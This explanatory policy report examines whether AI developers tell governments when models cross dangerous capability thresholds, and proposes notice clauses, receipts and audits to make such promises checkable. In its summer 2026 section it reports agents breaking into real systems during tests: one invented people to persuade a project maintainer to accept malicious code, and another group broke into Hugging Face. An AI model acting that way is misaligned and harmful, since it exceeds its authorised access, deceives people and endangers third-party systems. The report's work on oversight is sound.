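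Government testing has since become more common. By May 2026, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described companies submitting models for government review before releasing them widely. Officials who review models this way will often see a dangerous model before the public does, but they will know what the developer concluded about it only if the developer includes its conclusions with the model or they ask.

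### Automated AI research

None of the notices described so far is known to have concerned AI research. The briefing on Mythos Preview's "full capabilities" comes closest, since it could have covered the model's AI research skills as well as its hacking ability.

Officials would have had good reason to ask about them. Anthropic concluded in the system card that the model did not cross its AI research threshold, but held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model". Progress had sped up beyond the previous trend, which Anthropic attributed to advances by its human researchers. It estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times as much help from AI as those researchers were getting.

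It also investigated early claims by staff that Mythos had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real, but smaller than they first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, Mythos had reliably carried out an approach that a person specified.

Outside testers were more impressed. They gave Mythos a machine-learning problem with an unpublished solution, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. Based on a simplified version of the task, the testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to think of, test and implement the insights Mythos found. Anthropic names METR and Epoch AI among those who tested the model before release, and mentions other, unnamed partners who tested its AI research abilities. One of the unnamed partners could have been a government body.

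The lack of a known notice is weak evidence that governments were left uninformed. Anthropic had not declared the threshold crossed, so it had no crossing to report, and officials could read the public system card. A company could also have told an agency in confidence. But the system card came out six weeks after Anthropic's staff began using the model, and those weeks of internal use matter most for research automation. Neither Anthropic nor any government has said that officials heard about the model during that time.

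### The break-ins of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to be contained. Although these were incidents rather than capability findings, officials could still learn from them what a model could do.

In one case, the UK government's AISI was itself testing the hacking abilities of several models, and had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards. Its researchers recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs, according to Ticong. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no harm.

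British officials had the evidence in their own records and did not depend on Anthropic to tell them. UK AISI reported the behaviour, and Anthropic acknowledged in August that failures in its security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed to the incident. The company then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment. A few weeks later, it reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI until after release. No source links that decision to the pause, but if they are linked, the government's discovery of the incident through testing led to a reduction in government testing.

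It is much less clear when officials learned of the other break-ins, and from whom. OpenAI was publicly discussing its agents' attack on Hugging Face by August, so officials would have heard of it by then at the latest. They may have heard earlier from OpenAI, Hugging Face or someone else. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack, and the White House task force did not demand prompt reports until October.

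### The cases

The last column of the table grades the evidence for what officials received. "Unknown" means the available evidence does not show whether the company gave notice.

| Date | Finding or event | What officials received | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic cannot rule out that Claude Opus 4 needs ASL-3 | US and UK institutes tested the model before release | press report of a company document |
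| | | notice under the clause then in force | unknown |
| 2025 | two Google models reach alert thresholds | notice before publication | unknown |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology | UK AISI tested safeguards from May | company statement |
| | | notice of the rating before launch | unknown |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity | notice of the rating before launch | unknown |
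| By 29 March 2026 | Mythos Preview makes large cyberattacks likelier | private warnings to top US officials | unnamed sources |
| Before 7 April 2026 | Mythos Preview's capabilities | briefings for CISA, CAISI and other senior US officials | company statement, confirmed by a named executive |
| Spring 2026 | Mythos Preview's hacking ability | UK AISI's own test results | government confirmation |
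| June 2026 | release of Fable 5 | several advance notices to US officials | unnamed source |
| August 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra | notice before the public post | unknown |
| Summer 2026 (incident) | Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions in a UK AISI test | UK AISI's own records | government confirmation |
| July 2026 (incident) | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | notice before the public heard | unknown |

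## How outsiders could check whether a promise was kept

If a company promises to tell the government about dangerous capabilities and a year passes without any news, outsiders can't tell from the silence whether it kept its promise. Its models may not have crossed a threshold, or one may have crossed and the company told an agency in private, as promised. The company broke its promise only if a model crossed a threshold and the company didn't tell the government.

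### What silence is worth

Outsiders can learn little from the absence of a public notice, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose there is a 30% chance that one of a company's models crosses a threshold during the year. If that happens, there is an 80% chance that the company tells the government, and half of all such notices later become public.

| What happened | Chance | What the public sees |
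|---|---|---|
| No model crossed a threshold | 70% | nothing |
| A model crossed, and the company's notice became public | 12% | the notice |
| A model crossed, and the company's notice stayed private | 12% | nothing |
| A model crossed, and the company told nobody | 6% | nothing |

The public sees nothing in 88% of cases, including the 6% in which the company has broken its promise. After a silent year, the chance of a breach is therefore 0.06/0.88, or about 7%. It was 6% before the year began, so outsiders learn almost nothing from the silence.

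Now suppose the company publicly announces that a model crossed the threshold. If no notice comes to light, the company either sent one privately (12%) or sent none (6%), so the chance of a breach rises to 0.06/0.18, or 33%. If all notices also become public and none appears after a known crossing, the chance of a breach is 100%.

To check whether a developer kept its promise, outsiders need to know whether a model crossed a threshold and whether the government received a notice. Publishing only the notices would help much less than publishing both. Suppose there is a 70% chance that no model crossed a threshold and a 6% chance that one did but the developer didn't notify the government. If no notice was published, the chance of a breach would be 6 in 76, or about 8%.

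Waiting longer doesn't help much either. A company that would tell the government only 20% of the time would be silent in 97% of years, compared with 88% for the more honest company. Even ten silent years in a row would be less than three times as likely from the less honest company as from the more honest one.

All this assumes that the promise has a deadline. Without one, a company can always answer that it hasn't sent the notice yet.

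### Finding out about a crossing

When the public learns that a model has crossed a threshold, the news usually comes from the company, in an announcement or a new model's system card. Anthropic's Risk Reports are a better source on models it keeps in-house. In each report, Anthropic must address whether its models have crossed a threshold. It must also review its decisions since the last report to start using risky models in-house, and explain how it made those decisions and whether they still seem reasonable.

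However, the reports may omit an in-house model whose only new danger is biological, and the policy does not require Anthropic to record in them whether it told a government about a crossing. One extra line in each report would be enough to record this. Anthropic already grades itself in public on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals, and reported in April 2026 that it had met two of them. It could report its notices to governments in the same way.

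The company writes these documents itself, which is their obvious weakness. Outside reviewers of a Risk Report can partly correct for this because they may publish their disagreements, including any concerns about how Anthropic behaved during the review. But they must not disclose confidential information, which includes matters of national security, so a reviewer who learned whether Anthropic had notified an agency might be unable to report it.

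### Finding the promise that applied

An outsider judging whether a company kept its promise needs the wording in force at the time. Anthropic keeps dated copies of every version of its policy online, so anyone can confirm that the notice clause applied when the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and was gone by the time it announced Mythos Preview.

Dated copies also let outsiders catch a company weakening its promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared successive frameworks from xAI and Google DeepMind. In February 2025 xAI committed to notify law enforcement "immediately", but in August it wrote only that it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind took a number out of its AI research threshold. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration, so outsiders could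 at least have argued about whether progress had doubled, but version 3.0 mentions only "historical rates".

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They contrast the changes with Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which came with a long public explanation of why the company had dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally. That contrast is fair for the pause pledge but not for the notice clause, which Anthropic dropped without comment.

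Every developer should keep an archive of its promises, since doing so costs little money. The archive contains only what the company promised, though, so outsiders still have to find out what the company did.

### Asking the government

An agency could confirm or deny in one sentence that it received a notice. Government bodies can also disclose much more, as UK AISI did when it published its own test results for Mythos Preview. But officials may not want to answer. CISA declined to comment on Mythos even after Anthropic publicly named it among the agencies briefed.

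A denial is also hard to interpret if the company could choose whom to tell. Anthropic's old clause let it notify any "relevant" federal office, so CAISI could have truthfully denied receiving a notice even if Anthropic had sent one to the Department of Energy. If the promise names CAISI as the recipient, a denial from CAISI is close to proof of a breach.

Anyone can also request a federal agency's records under the US Freedom of Information Act, and the agency normally has 20 working days to respond. The Act exempts classified material, trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court made the commercial exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Information can now qualify without proof that its release would cause substantial competitive harm, if the company customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government on an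 assurance of privacy.

Most of a capability notice would probably qualify for the trade-secret exemption. The date and the sender's name are harder to describe as trade secrets, so a journalist would do better to request a log of notices than the notices themselves. Even then, an agency can refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if the answer would reveal exempt information. California's SB 53 goes further and exempts developers' incident reports and in-house risk summaries from the state's public-records law altogether. No capability notice is known to have become public through a records request.

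Legislators have more power to check. An agency cannot use the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions to withhold information from Congress, and committees can subpoena companies and take sensitive evidence in closed session. A committee could ask a company for its list of threshold findings and CAISI for its list of notices, then publish only whether the two match.

However, a committee investigates what its majority wants to investigate. Few legislators are likely to ask about a model they have never heard of, yet questions are most needed about the models developers keep in-house.

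### Looking inside the company

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it has followed the main procedural commitments in its policy. The reviewer does not judge whether Anthropic's decisions were good. That is a serious limit for most purposes, but notifying a government is a procedural step, so the reviewer would only have to check whether Anthropic sent the notice on time.

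The current policy has no notice clause for the reviewer to check, and it does not commit Anthropic to publishing the results of these reviews. The earlier policy had the clause and also provided for reviews, so a review covering May 2025 could have established whether Anthropic told the US government about Claude Opus 4. If a review did establish this, Anthropic could publish the finding now.

Anthropic's review of its own first year under the policy shows some of what a compliance check can catch. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit. It had also tested without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area had not designed the tests to demonstrate the safety margin that the policy required. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

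Anthropic could measure how late its evaluations were, to the day, because its policy set an interval between them. (It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing.) A reviewer could check a promise of 72-hour notice just as precisely, but could not check a promise to tell the government at some unspecified time.

Such reviews are not standard in the industry. Of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied, G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, made the firmest commitment, promising annual external audits of its compliance with its framework. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. None promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, so a company could commission a review and withhold an unfavorable result.

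The auditors due under the September accord will check that companies' controls and monitoring work. In testing the monitoring, they should find out what happens when a model crosses a threshold, but the accord doesn't ask them to check whether the company told anyone outside. The White House task force could add that question. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Stan, 2026, *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*). He is well placed to find out what the agencies received.

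### Employees who speak up

Some employees will know about a broken promise before any auditor does. SB 53 protects staff at frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager that the company has broken the Act, or that it poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally and update them monthly on the investigation.

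If a company puts its promise in the framework that SB 53 obliges it to follow, a safety researcher who reports that it failed to notify the government has legal protection. This is another reason for companies to put the promise there. If the promise is only in a voluntary policy, the researcher has to argue that the failure to notify was dangerous, or rely on the company's own rules for protection.

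Companies described some of those rules in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI said their whistleblowing policies cover violations of their public safety frameworks and protect people who report in good faith, even if they aren't certain. Anthropic and Meta said their policies also cover misleading statements about AI capabilities to outsiders such as regulators. OpenAI did not select that option, but noted that its policy protects disclosures to government agencies that enforce the law. Meta keeps its full policy private, so outsiders can't check its answers against the policy's wording. Google DeepMind reported no changes since the previous year.

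Written rules may not be enough to make people feel safe. The Future of Life Institute rates Meta's policy as reasonable but criticises the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what someone may say about a former employer. Anthropic promises in its safety policy not to use such agreements in ways that could stop people from publicly raising safety concerns.

Anthropic's staff can report breaches of the safety policy anonymously and choose among several recipients. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, and it "may" tell the public. But the current policy does not require Anthropic to tell any government about a dangerous model, so an employee who discovered that it had told none would have no breach to report.

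The people who test a model know that it crossed a threshold, while someone on the legal or policy team knows whether the company notified the government, so neither may know enough to suspect a broken promise. Anthropic already shares unredacted Risk Reports with its staff. It could attach a list of its notices to governments, so that the same people would see both facts.

### What the scorecards measure

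Several groups of researchers have graded companies on their safety promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed the sixteen companies that signed the commitments first announced in July 2023. The team broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

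One indicator was whether a company shared information with the government. Only Anthropic and OpenAI passed, because of their testing agreements with what is now CAISI. The researchers sensibly gave no credit for information that was already public, so Meta failed even though it claimed to have met the commitment by publishing material about its models. But an agreement to allow testing doesn't show that a company reported anything it had found.

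The fourteen failures are even harder to interpret, because a company scored zero if the researchers found no public document showing that it had shared information, even if it had sent private notices. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept commitments without publishing any evidence. They recommend that future commitments include a way for the public to check them, such as a report from each company after six months on what it has done.

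Asking the companies directly has not supplied the missing information. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier investigation in which MIT Technology Review contacted the seven original signatories a year after the announcement. Six replied. The magazine found evidence of progress on technical work such as watermarking, but less on sharing information.

Stelling and colleagues scored the wording of twelve companies' safety frameworks, not the companies' conduct, against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 54%.

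One criterion covers sharing information with governments and other companies. Anthropic and G42 each scored 90% on it, while seven of the twelve companies scored 25% or less. G42 promises "more detailed information" to the government of the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic earned its score partly with the notice clause that it has since deleted, so the score no longer reflects its current policy.

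The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is broader. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the index as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement.

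The institute defines the index's "Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications" indicator as reporting serious incidents to governments and peers, not capability findings. It is one of ten indicators in its category. Reviewers decide for themselves how much weight to give each one and award a single grade for the category, so readers can't work out a separate grade for notification. The institute adds that it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true.

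It urges OpenAI to commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. Its main recommendations to Anthropic include restoring the pause pledge but don't mention the notification clause, which Anthropic dropped in the same rewrite.

| Company | White House commitments overall (Wang and colleagues) | Sharing with government (Wang and colleagues) | Wording on information sharing (Stelling and colleagues) | Information-sharing category (Future of Life Institute) |
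|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | pass | 90% | B+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | pass | 10% | B- |
| Google | 77% | fail | 50% | B- |
| Amazon | 67% | fail | 75% | not graded |

OpenAI passes one test of sharing with the government but scores 10% on another because the researchers measured different things. It had agreed to let officials test its models, but its framework did not specify what it would tell them. None of these studies checks whether a company that found a dangerous capability then notified a government.

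A better study would start by listing every case in which a company declared that a model had crossed a threshold, or that it couldn't rule this out. Researchers could then ask both the company and the agencies it would likely have told whether it gave notice and when, and record a refusal to answer separately from a "no". They could start with Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, for which one person could send the letters in an afternoon.

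### A clause and a receipt

A company could make its promise much easier to check with a clause like this one:

> If we conclude, or cannot rule out, that any model has crossed a capability threshold in this policy, we will send CAISI our test results and a description of our safeguards. We will do this even if we do not plan to release the model and believe our safeguards are adequate. We will send the notice within 72 hours of obtaining results that could reasonably support such a conclusion, and before we announce it publicly. We will publish CAISI's receipt within 90 days. Each year an outside reviewer will compare our test records with our receipts and publish whether any receipts are missing.

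The 72 hours start when the test results come in, not when an executive signs off. The words "before we announce it publicly" address cases like Astra, which OpenAI announced so quickly that a 72-hour limit alone would have allowed it to tell the government after the public.

CAISI would have to agree to issue receipts, and a company cannot promise that on CAISI's behalf. Until CAISI agrees, the company could publish a dated statement that it had sent a notice. This would be weaker evidence than a receipt, but CAISI could contradict the statement if it were false.

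The receipt itself could be very short:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Sender | Example AI |
| Recipient | CAISI |
| Policy version in force | 4.1, effective 1 February 2027 |
| Results obtained | 2 March 2027, 10:00 |
| Notice received | 4 March 2027, 15:30 |
| Test results enclosed | yes |
| Safeguards described | yes |
| Fingerprint of the notice | a 64-character code |

Readers could see that the notice arrived after 53.5 hours, well within the limit, but they would not learn the model's name, which threshold it had crossed or how it scored.

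The fingerprint prevents anyone from quietly replacing the notice later. A standard program called SHA-256 turns any file into a 64-character code. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the file. In a dispute, a reviewer can run the program on the notice in CAISI's files and compare the result with the published code. The company should add a long string of random characters to the notice before making the fingerprint, so that nobody can guess the wording of a short, formulaic notice and test each guess against the code.

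A receipt can't show that the enclosed test results were sound. The company also supplies the date and time it obtained them, so the reviewer needs to check these against the company's logs.

### If the notice itself is a secret

Officials and companies may object that the mere existence of a notice is sensitive. Suppose Example AI releases nothing in the spring of 2027 but publishes a receipt dated March. A foreign intelligence service or a competitor could infer that the company has a dangerous unreleased model, which might be worth stealing. Leaving the threshold off the receipt helps only a little, because a policy may contain just four or five thresholds.

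This objection is weak when the company is going to publish the finding anyway. OpenAI named both Astra and the type of danger in its announcement, so a receipt would have added nothing that a spy could use. The objection is much stronger for an in-house model with an ability in biology that nobody outside the company suspects. But in that case the government also badly needs the notice, and the public is unlikely to find out if it never arrives.

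Waiting 90 days to publish the receipt would solve part of the problem by giving the company time to improve its security. CAISI could extend the delay in writing if the danger remained, but the extensions would need a limit, perhaps a year in total. Otherwise the public would again have to guess what the absence of a receipt meant.

For the most sensitive cases, the company could keep the receipts secret from the public. The reviewer would see them and the test records, but would publish only whether any receipts were missing. A spy would learn nothing about the company's models from a report that none were missing, because that would be true whether the company had reported every crossing or had none to report.

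The public would still learn a lot about the company's honesty. In the earlier example, the chance of a breach after a silent year was about 7%. Suppose the reviewer notices 90% of missing receipts and never raises a false alarm. Then the probability of an undetected breach is only 0.6%, and the chance of a breach after a silent year and a clean review is 0.006/0.826, or about 0.7%. The two facts can stay private as long as someone trustworthy can see both.

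The 90% detection rate is optimistic if a company is determined to hide something, because a reviewer can't match a receipt to a finding that nobody wrote down. If staff kept half of the unreported crossings out of the records, the reviewer would catch only 45% of breaches, and the chance of a breach after a clean review would be about 4%. So the reviewer should also interview the people who ran the tests, without their managers in the room.
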